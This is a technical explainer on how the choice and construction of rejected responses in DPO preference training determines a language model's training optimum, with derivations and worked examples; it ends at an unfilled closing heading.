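# Choosing negative examples when training language models from preferences: how the way they are made determines what the model learns

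## How a model learns from preferred and rejected responses

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that predict text. A model first learns from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and gives good answers. One common method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected response, also called the negative.

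Developers can get negative examples by asking people to mark the worse of two answers, taking an answer from a weaker model, or deliberately making a good answer worse. The model being trained learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, so changing the rejected response changes what it learns, even when the preferred response stays the same.

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model trained on, lists three methods commonly used in this later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and receives rewards for them. Of the three, only direct preference optimization (DPO), which usually follows supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

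### Probabilities, pairs and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Real responses can run to hundreds of tokens, which makes the product tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, called the log-probability. This is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which in the example is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response.

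A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two examples in their textbook chapter *Post-training*. In the first, someone asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred reply is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected one reasons that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. In the second, the prompt asks what malaria is. The preferred reply cites a definition from a public health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Only the preferred malaria reply answers the question, whereas the two garlic replies differ in several small ways, and the data do not record which difference led to the preference.

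To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

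The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities.

### The DPO loss

The older procedure has two stages. Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to people's choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that this network scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can supply the score, which removes the need for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a single pair, their loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

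$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the preferred response and $b$ the rejected one. The model being trained gives $a$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each of the two terms in the large brackets is a score, also called the implicit reward. It equals β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The score is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was at the start. The constant β sets how far the model moves for a given preference. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs.

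Suppose β is 0.1, the value that the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives for a recent model, and take one pair partway through training:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −12 | −10 |
| Log-probability, model in training | −11 | −14 |
| Score (0.1 × the change) | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The difference in score is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, the two models were identical, so both scores were zero and the loss was −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The reference model assigned a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, and the trained model reverses that order.

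The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If training had instead brought the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses to −13 and −20, the scores would be −0.1 and −1.0 and the loss would be lower still, about 0.34, even though the preferred response would be less likely than at the start. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement.

β also scales the score difference, so a smaller β lets the model move further before the loss gets close to zero. In the table, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the loss is still well above zero. With β = 5, the same shift would give a score difference of 25 and a loss of almost zero, so further training would change the model very little.

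### Learning by contrast

DPO is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns what some data look like by learning to distinguish them from other data. For example, a program learning to recognise handwritten sevens among random specks of ink can succeed by checking for a continuous line. If the alternatives are handwritten ones, it has to attend to the horizontal stroke. What the program learns about the same sevens therefore depends on the alternatives. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) started from InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss in which the model has to pick the right item out of several, and derived the DPO loss as the special case with two responses and one clear winner.

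A model trained on preference pairs can learn the difference between two responses, and not simply the better response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small Llama model that initially produced an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. The model was trained with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it produced 81.1 headings per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone lowered the count to 4.4. DPO with the preferred and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, the count barely changed. Three headings was fewer than the model's usual number, so the preferred response alone gave it no reason to add any. The increase came from the contrast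 with the rejected response, which favoured more headings without indicating how many were enough.

### Where negatives come from

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes two responses, a person picks the one they prefer, and the other becomes the negative. Jurafsky and Martin note that a person who picks a single favourite among N responses supplies N − 1 pairs, and a person who ranks them all supplies N(N − 1)/2. A second model now often replaces the person. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that most of the popular datasets use a strong model to rate the responses.

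A weaker model is an easier source of rejected responses. In their larger experiments, Geng and colleagues paired each response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a half-size model from the same family, and assumed that the larger model's response was better.

Negatives can also come from the model's own samples. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a DPO setup for factual questions in which the base model answers each question 16 times. Its most frequent wrong answer becomes the negative, and the true answer is the preferred response. That wrong answer is a hard negative, meaning that the current model scores it highly, which makes it difficult to tell from the preferred response. If a judge is available, developers can draw N samples and use the best as the preferred response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two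 common choices for the negative, the worst of the N samples and a random one of the rest.

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used two further sources of negative examples. One is responses to other prompts, which don't have to be generated because the dataset already contains them. The other is edited copies of the preferred response. They either redrew 15% of its tokens from the model's own predictions or cut it off at a random point and added the token that marks the end.

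Edits can also introduce specific types of error. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) describes negatives for a task in which the model extracts items from pairs of narratives. Each negative omits a correct item, adds a false one, or replaces one with another. The wrong items come from the same pair of narratives so that they are plausible. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) describes generating 3,000 faulty responses, each with one of five error types chosen at random, and then training a separate model on them to produce faulty responses in bulk.

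Researchers can also ask a model for a bad answer. For a comparison run, Feng and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to give unhelpful replies. Asked when Virgin Australia started operating, the model replied that the airline "definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places."

Some methods in this area have the same or similar names, so it is safer to identify them by their authors. "Contrastive preference optimization" (CPO) refers to at least two methods. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, work on machine translation. They drop the reference model from the loss, add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred translation, and use scoring models to pick the best and worst of three translations. Feng and colleagues keep the reference model, compare each genuine text with several synthetic negatives at once, and use no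 preference judgements. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents another method, based on a different account of how people choose, and tests it on simulated robot manipulation.

### One response, four negatives

Take the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and the preferred response "Yeast in the dough ferments sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas." Here are four ways to make a negative for it:

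| Alteration | Resulting negative |
|---|---|
| Token swap | Yeast in the dough ferments sugar and gives off carbon Tuesday, and the gluten traps the gas. |
| Truncation | Yeast in the dough ferments sugar and gives off |
| Inserted factual error | Yeast in the dough ferments sugar and gives off oxygen, and the gluten traps the gas. |
| Answer to another question | The Danube passes through Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade on its way to the Black Sea. |

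In the first three rows, the negative starts with the same words as the preferred response. Those words have the same probabilities in both responses, so they cancel in the DPO loss, which contrasts the responses only from the first word where they differ.

Swapping in "Tuesday" could teach the model that words should fit their surroundings, which any competent model already knows. The pair still affects training because scores measure change from the reference model, so even an absurd negative starts with a score of zero, and training will push it lower. If "holds" replaced "traps" instead, the negative would be as good as the original, and the model would learn an arbitrary preference between synonyms.

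A model trained on truncated negatives could learn to finish its sentences. It could also simply learn that longer responses are better, because the preferred response in every such pair is longer. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* guards against this kind of shortcut by making replacements the largest share of the negatives, so that length is a less reliable sign of which response is preferred.

Only the factual error among the four concerns what yeast does. Only experiments can show whether training on many such pairs makes a model more accurate about other facts or just less likely to use particular words.

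The sentence about the Danube is a bad response only because it answers a different question. If each response in a dataset appears equally often as the preferred response to its own prompt and as a negative for another prompt, the text alone doesn't distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. The model can then only learn to match responses to prompts. An instruction-following model mostly does that already, so this training may add little.

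### Labelled and constructed pairs

In a labelled pair, a human or model judge ranks the two responses after they are written. In a constructed pair, the way the responses are made fixes their ranking in advance, without a judge comparing them. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a training run that used both kinds. For writing tasks, a reward model scored sampled responses. For safety, the developers used a system prompt to make the model refuse and took that refusal as the preferred response. The DPO loss treats both kinds of pair identically, but the score that training recovers means something different for each.

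When a judge labels the pairs, the score reflects the judge's preferences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup as drawing two responses, then labelling them according to the Bradley–Terry model. How often a pair comes up affects how much evidence there is about it, but the chance that $a$ beats $b$ depends only on the judge.

No judge compares the responses in constructed pairs, so the only evidence of preference is how often each response appears as preferred or rejected. Suppose a good generator produces response A with probability 0.3 and response B with probability 0.1, while a bad generator produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2. If the two generators sample independently, A appears as preferred over B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and B over A with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Among pairs that contain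 both responses, A is therefore preferred six times out of seven.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They also proved that a response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. Pan and colleagues show that the same ratio determines which model minimises the DPO loss.

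If a strong and a weak model are equally likely to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, that answer scores zero even though it is correct. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. When that happens, a constructed pair still uses the better response as the negative, although a judge could catch the error and reverse the pair.

Pairs with edited negatives are also constructed, but they break the assumption that the two responses are independent. The cut-off sentence about yeast, for example, is always paired with the full sentence it was cut from. What the model learns from such pairs therefore depends on the perturbation rule $K(b \mid a)$, the probability that the editing procedure turns a preferred response $a$ into the negative $b$.

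## Mathematical results: how the negatives determine the optimum

For a fixed prompt, response $a$ appears as the preferred response with probability $p(a)$, and the perturbation rule turns it into a negative $b$ with probability $K(b \mid a)$. The rule can ignore $a$, so this also covers negatives chosen independently of it, such as samples from a weaker model. The optimum is the model that would minimise the DPO loss given unlimited data and the ability to represent any distribution over responses. No real model has either, but the optimum is the target of training and can be derived exactly in a few lines of algebra.

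### Deriving the optimum

Write $s(y)$ for the score of a response, $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, and take two different responses $a$ and $b$. The data contain the pair with $a$ preferred and $b$ rejected with probability $w_{ab} = p(a)K(b \mid a)$. They contain the opposite pair with probability $w_{ba} = p(b)K(a \mid b)$. If $d = s(a) - s(b)$, these two responses contribute

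$$-w_{ab}\log\sigma(d) - w_{ba}\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the average loss. Raising $d$ lowers the loss on pairs where $a$ is the preferred response and raises it on pairs where $b$ is, so the best value lies where the two effects balance. The derivative with respect to $d$ is $-w_{ab}\,\sigma(-d) + w_{ba}\,\sigma(d)$, which equals zero when $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = w_{ab}/w_{ba}$. The left side simplifies to $e^d$, so

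$$s(a) - s(b) = \log\frac{p(a)\,K(b \mid a)}{p(b)\,K(a \mid b)}$$

The second derivative is always positive, so no other value does better. If $a$ beats $b$ three times as often as it loses to $b$, the best score for $a$ is higher than the score for $b$ by log 3 (about 1.1). This difference is the same whether the two meet in 10% of the pairs or in 0.01%, because it depends only on the ratio of wins to losses.

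There is a catch. Scores belong to responses and not to pairs, so the differences have to add up: the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus the gap between $b$ and $c$ must equal the gap between $a$ and $c$. The equation can hold for all three pairs only if

$$K(b \mid a)\,K(c \mid b)\,K(a \mid c) = K(a \mid b)\,K(b \mid c)\,K(c \mid a)$$

and the same must be true of longer loops. The distribution $p$ cancels out, so this is a condition on the editing procedure alone.

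Some editing procedures produce preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three phrasings A, B and C are equally common among the preferred responses. To make the negatives, an editor turns A into B, B into C and C into A 80% of the time, and uses the remaining phrasing otherwise. In the resulting data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by four to one. The best compromise gives all three the same score, so the model stays where it started despite the strong pattern in the data. The loss stays at 0.69, whereas a model free to predict each pair separately would reach 0.50.

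When the scores do exist, converting them back into probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{w_{ab}}{w_{ba}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) prove this relation for preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, wherever the pairs come from. They interpret DPO as estimating how often one order occurs relative to the other and representing that ratio with the language model's own probabilities.

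### Negatives drawn independently

Suppose the negatives come from a distribution $q$ regardless of which response they accompany, so that $K(b \mid a) = q(b)$. The central equation becomes

$$s(a) - s(b) = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

Each response now has a score of its own, log $p/q$, and the differences add up automatically. The optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

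where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". This is Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues. They reach it by another route, differentiating the loss with respect to the model's probability for each response and checking that this choice makes every derivative zero. Their proof does not need the Bradley–Terry model, but it does need the preferred and rejected responses to be independent.

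Pan and colleagues also show that the same distribution solves a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for a response is log $p/q$ and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rearranging the terms shows that the objective moves the model towards the preferred distribution, moves it away from the negative distribution, and keeps it close to the reference model.

The example below has three possible responses with $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The preferred responses are the same in every row.

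| Negative distribution $q$ | Ratio $p/q$ | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Same as $p$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.004 |
| 0.75, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.8, 1.5, 2 | 0.19, 0.35, 0.47 | 0.09, 0.33, 0.58 |

With uniform negatives and β = 1, the model learns to match the distribution of preferred responses exactly. If the negatives have the same distribution as the preferred responses, training does not change the model, however good those responses are. Negatives concentrated on the worst response sharpen the model's preference for the best one.

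The last row is troubling because the first response makes up 60% of the preferred responses but ends up the least likely of the three, since it also makes up 75% of the negatives. The first response is preferred to the third with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the third to the first with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the data favour the third by five to two. Something like this could happen with an easy question, where a strong model gives the plain correct answer most of the time and a weak model gives it even more often because it has fewer alternatives.

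Halving β squares the ratios. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratios are those at β = 1 raised to the tenth power, and the optimum in the third row gives the first response more than 99.99% of the probability. With uniform negatives, the optimum is therefore $p$ only when β = 1, and a sharper version of $p$ when β is smaller.

DPO amounts to imitation if β = 1 and the negatives come from the reference model, because $q$ then cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula and the optimum is exactly $p$, as Pan and colleagues point out. They infer that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the negatives may matter less. They argue that two very different negative distributions can give similar ratios $p/q$ if they differ only where $p$ is small.

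That argument also requires the negatives to cover the responses that $p$ rarely produces. For example, with four responses, $p = (0.6, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01)$, a uniform reference and β = 1, negatives distributed as (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) lead to an optimum of about (0.59, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01), which is close to $p$. If the last two entries of the negative distribution change to 0.399 and 0.001, the optimum gives the fourth response 75% of the probability, because that response, though rare among the preferred responses, is ten times rarer among the negatives. A realistic reference model would reduce this effect by giving most bad responses a tiny probability. Still, the example suggests that the quality of negatives matters little only once they cover the responses the model should avoid. Pan and colleagues also tested their claim in training runs, which provide more direct evidence than the algebra.

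### Negatives made by editing

An edited negative depends on the response it came from, so the full equation with $K$ applies. The simplest case is a symmetric rule, one that turns $a$ into $b$ exactly as often as it turns $b$ into $a$. Picking a random position in a sentence and swapping the two words there is symmetric, because the same swap undoes itself. The two $K$ terms cancel and leave

$$s(a) - s(b) = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}, \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

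With a uniform reference and β = 1, this is $p$. If the preferred responses are instead samples from the reference model, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, which concentrates the model on the responses it already favoured. If the negatives were independent samples from the reference model, training would leave the model unchanged, even though the preferred responses are the same in both cases.

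Most edits are not symmetric. Suppose "traps" and "holds" are equally common in preferred answers about bread dough, but a synonym tool replaces "traps" with "holds" 30% of the time and makes the reverse change only 10% of the time. In the pairs that differ in this word, the sentence with "traps" is then the preferred one three times as often as the sentence with "holds", so the model learns to favour "traps". This preference comes entirely from the tool's replacement rates, since the preferred answers use both words equally often.

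An asymmetric rule still has a tidy optimum if it satisfies a condition called detailed balance. This means that for some distribution $q$,

$$q(a)\,K(b \mid a) = q(b)\,K(a \mid b)$$

for every pair. In words, if the texts started out distributed as $q$, the editor would turn $a$ into $b$ as often as $b$ into $a$. Substituting this into the central equation gives log $p/q$ as the score again, so the edited negatives have the same effect as independent negatives from $q$. A symmetric rule is the special case where $q$ is uniform. If every edit the rule can make is also one it can undo, detailed balance is in fact equivalent to the loop condition above, so these are exactly the rules for which the scores exist.

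One way to get detailed balance is to blank out a random token and redraw it from its probability given all the other tokens. Then $q$ is the distribution those probabilities come from. One of the methods Feng and colleagues used redraws tokens from a model's predictions, but a left-to-right language model predicts each token from the earlier ones only. With such a model, the probability of changing an early token and then a later one differs from the probability of making the same changes in the other order, so in general the loop condition fails and the optimum is a compromise.

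### One-way edits

Truncation only shortens a response, so if $a$ is a full sentence and $b$ is its first half, then $K(a \mid b) = 0$ and the ratio in the central equation has a zero in the denominator. The loss on such a pair is 0.31 when the score difference is 1, 0.049 at 3 and 0.0067 at 5. It keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum, so there is no finite optimum. The same happens with a rule that could in principle be reversed, such as word swapping, if the preferred responses never contain scrambled text.

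What the model learns then depends on when training stops. If gradient descent could adjust the score difference freely, the difference would grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training time would add about 0.69 to it. With β = 0.1, that increase would multiply the odds of the full sentence over the truncated one by about a thousand.

Some regularisation makes the optimum finite. For example, deliberately reversing 5% of the pairs would cap the score difference at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. At β = 0.1 that still allows the odds to change by a factor of several trillion, so in practice the length of training would probably still determine the result.

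Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, deal with the same difficulty in a related method. That method, direct density ratio optimization, estimates the ratio between the preferred and rejected distributions from separate sets of responses, without pairing them. The ratio diverges wherever one distribution covers responses that the other does not, and they identify this as one reason why training is unstable. Their remedy is to compare the preferred distribution with a mixture of the two:

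$$\frac{p(y)}{\alpha\,p(y) + (1-\alpha)\,q(y)}$$

The ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model can never exceed $1/\alpha$, even if the response never appears as a negative. With $\alpha = 0.25$, training stops raising the probability of a preferred response once it is four times as likely as under the reference model.

Takahashi and colleagues prove that their method converges to $p$ as the amount of data grows, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. The proof assumes that the reference model's output is that mixture of preferred and rejected responses, with the same α for every prompt. This is reasonable if people have sorted the model's own samples into good and bad. It is hard to believe if the negatives were made by editing, for example by cutting good answers in half, because no ordinary chatbot produces a mixture of good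 answers and truncated copies of them.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

The central equation fixes only the difference between two scores, and only for responses that the data connect, either directly or through a chain of pairs. Edited negatives are usually close to the response they came from, so the data split into families, each containing a response and its edited copies. The data contain no comparisons between families.

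Suppose A and B are two good answers to the same question, and A′ and B′ are edited copies of them. In the data A beats A′ by three to one and B beats B′ by three to one. With a uniform reference and β = 1, both of the following models minimise the loss:

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

Model 2 is nine times as likely to answer with A as with B, and no pair in the data justifies that ratio. The loss would be no higher if B were the much better answer. Adding some independently sampled negatives would connect the families. In theory a few would be enough, because only the ratio of wins to losses matters, but with limited data a rare comparison gives a noisy estimate.

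The same gap exists between the responses in the data and all other possible text. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a model that minimises the DPO loss still does so if one multiplies its probabilities for all the covered responses by the same factor and spreads the remaining probability over other text in any way. The loss alone therefore does not rule out likelihood displacement, since a model could minimise it while giving the responses in its training data a combined probability of 1%.

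Pan and colleagues use a related theorem to argue that DPO cannot promote an excellent answer that nobody sampled, because a gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. The proof treats the score of each response as a separate quantity, but in a neural network the same parameters affect every response. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model on a single pair for one step, the preferred response became more likely, and so did another response with a similar meaning that was not in the data. Real models can therefore promote responses missing from the data, but this depends on how the network generalises.

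### A loss that corrects for the editing rule

Statisticians faced this problem before DPO existed. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) gives a method for fitting models that assign each possible data point $y$ a positive number $\phi(y)$, where these numbers do not sum to 1. Their sum is often impractical to compute. The method trains the model to tell real data points from altered copies of them, and it doesn't need the sum because the sum cancels when comparing two points.

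Their loss has the same logistic form as DPO, but with an extra term in the difference:

$$\log\phi(a) - \log\phi(b) + \log\frac{K(b \mid a)}{K(a \mid b)}$$

They prove that with unlimited data the loss has a unique minimum, where this whole expression equals $\log[p(a)K(b \mid a)/(p(b)K(a \mid b))]$. The $K$ terms appear on both sides and cancel, so $\phi$ is proportional to $p$. How the data is altered doesn't affect the target, as long as the alterations can go in both directions. This holds even for the circular editor that turns A into B, B into C and C into A.

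A theorem about unlimited data does not by itself guarantee that estimates from finite samples approach the right answer as the samples grow. Ceylan and Gutmann did not work through the technical conditions for a full proof, but tested this in simulations. They fitted a five-dimensional bell curve with 15 unknown parameters and a signal-separation model with 16, each in 100 random versions. The errors fell steadily as the samples grew. With more altered copies per data point, they approached those of maximum likelihood, the standard method when the total is known.

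DPO has no such correction, so its optimum depends on the editing rule. Adding the same term to the DPO loss would change the optimum to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$ for any two-way rule, but this requires knowing the probability of each edit in both directions. Those probabilities are easy to find for random swaps from a fixed list, but nearly impossible to find for a language model told to "insert a subtle mistake".

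The correction might also be a bad idea. A procedure for inserting factual errors introduces them far more often than it removes them, and this asymmetry marks accurate text as better. The correction would cancel the asymmetry, leaving only the information in $p$. The editing rule was a nuisance for Ceylan and Gutmann because they wanted an accurate description of the data, but it can be the main source of the preference for someone building preference pairs. The correction makes sense for accidental asymmetries, like the synonym tool's bias against "traps", but a developer would have to know which asymmetries are accidental.

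### Choosing negatives to reach a given target

The formula for independent negatives also works backwards. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which negatives would train the reference model into a chosen target $\pi^*$. They assume that the preferred responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on those responses. Setting $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $q$ gives

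$$q(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

The ideal negatives look like samples from the reference model, with extra weight on whatever the target should produce less often. The best negatives therefore depend on how the reference model behaves and how that behavior should change. Won and colleagues offer this as a way to resolve a disagreement in the field, since the formula implies that neither side is right in general. Some researchers want the largest possible gap in quality between the preferred response and the negative, and others want the two to differ only in small details.

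Suppose the reference model gives three responses the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With β = 1, the ideal negatives have the distribution (0.30, 0.37, 0.33). With β = 0.1, the distribution is (0.48, 0.31, 0.21), nearly the same as the reference model's. A small β magnifies small differences between the preferred and rejected responses, so the two need to differ only slightly.

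The formula also magnifies errors. If one response appears among the negatives 10% more often than it should, then at β = 0.1 its odds against the other responses are too low by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Nobody controls the distribution of negatives that precisely for real text, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of an effect than for setting exact proportions of negatives. Won and colleagues acknowledge a more basic obstacle, which is that anyone who could compute $\pi^*$ would not need to train towards it. They suggest approximating it, for instance by repeated refinement with a strong teacher model.

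Won and colleagues tested the theory on a small synthetic problem with 32 possible responses. They drew the reference model's logits (the numbers that a model converts into probabilities) from a normal distribution and divided them by a constant τ to get the target's logits. The target is sharper than the reference when τ is below 1 and flatter when τ is above 1. They then sampled preferred responses from the reference model and negatives from the ideal distribution for β = 1, and compared DPO with four other losses (SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO). DPO came closest to the target at every value of τ they report, even though the comparison favored the other losses. For those, they searched over settings and kept whichever came nearest to the target at any point in training.

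The result is good evidence that the algebra is right and that ordinary gradient descent can find the optimum when each response has its own adjustable number. It is weaker evidence about the merits of DPO, because the negatives came from a formula derived for DPO and the other losses have different optima. The experiment also involved no language, and its setting of 32 responses with unlimited samples is very different from a chatbot's.

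Won and colleagues also trained a real model, Mistral 7B, on two instruction datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They compared the usual score with one that omits the reference model. Omitting it treats preferences as describing the target directly, rather than the change needed to reach it. A separate reward model gave higher ratings to responses from the model trained with the usual score. This supports including $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula, but the comparison did not test the prediction about ideal negatives on real text.

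### When a judge labels the pairs

So far the negatives have determined the optimum. With labelled pairs that can stop being true. Suppose a sampler $\mu$ produces two responses independently, and a judge then picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model with scores $r$. The pair with $a$ preferred over $b$ occurs with probability $2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, and the reverse with probability $2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. The sampler cancels in the ratio, leaving $s(a) - s(b) = r(a) - r(b)$ and

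$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rafailov and colleagues originally derived this optimum for DPO. Kim, Bai and colleagues restate it in a form that makes clear that it doesn't depend on the sampler. Drawing worse or more varied responses changes which scores can be learned from the data, but not the scores themselves.

Pan and colleagues' formula applies to the same loss, but $q$ matters in it because the responses are paired differently. Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B three times out of four. If every pair contains one of each, A makes up 75% of the preferred responses and 25% of the negatives, and DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference learns to favour A by three to one. Shuffling the negatives gives each preferred response a random one. A then beats B with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and loses with probability 0.25 × 0.25, so the ratio becomes nine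 to one. The distributions of preferred responses and negatives are the same in both datasets, so the optimum also depends on how the responses are paired.

The independence from the sampler also depends on combining DPO with Bradley–Terry labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call it fragile in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. (They are not the Chen and He who linked DPO to InfoNCE.) Most of their results concern identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. IPO trains the difference in log-ratios between the preferred response and the negative towards a fixed number, $1/(2\beta)$. One advantage is that the target is finite even when the same response in a pair is always preferred. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the negative by about 148.

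For labelled pairs, the optimum of IPO is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_b \mu(b)\,P(a \text{ beats } b)\right)$$

so a response gains according to its average chance of beating whatever the sampler produces. (In their notation β stands for the inverse of the constant used here.) This average depends on the opposition even when the judge follows Bradley–Terry perfectly. Take three responses with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1. Under a uniform sampler, IPO makes the best response 7.7 times as likely as the middle one, and the middle one 7.7 times as likely as the worst. If the sampler draws the best response 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the factors become 9.3 and 5.3. DPO would give the same result in both cases.

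The ranking, at least, is preserved here. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the judge is strongly transitive, as all Bradley–Terry judges are. Strong transitivity means that if $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. They also show that, under a further condition on the preferences, sampling good responses more often widens the gaps between them. The model then distinguishes more sharply between the best responses, but its answers become less varied.

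For other judges, the sampler can change which response ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. Under a uniform sampler, A wins about 51% of its comparisons on average and B wins 63%, so IPO ranks B first even though A beats it head to head. If the sampler draws A 99% of the time, A ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that no sampler chosen in advance avoids this problem for every set of preferences. A suitable sampler exists for each set, but finding it requires already knowing the preferences. They also construct preferences with a consistent ranking for which changing the sampler can move the best response to any place except last.

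### Which assumptions fail for real language models

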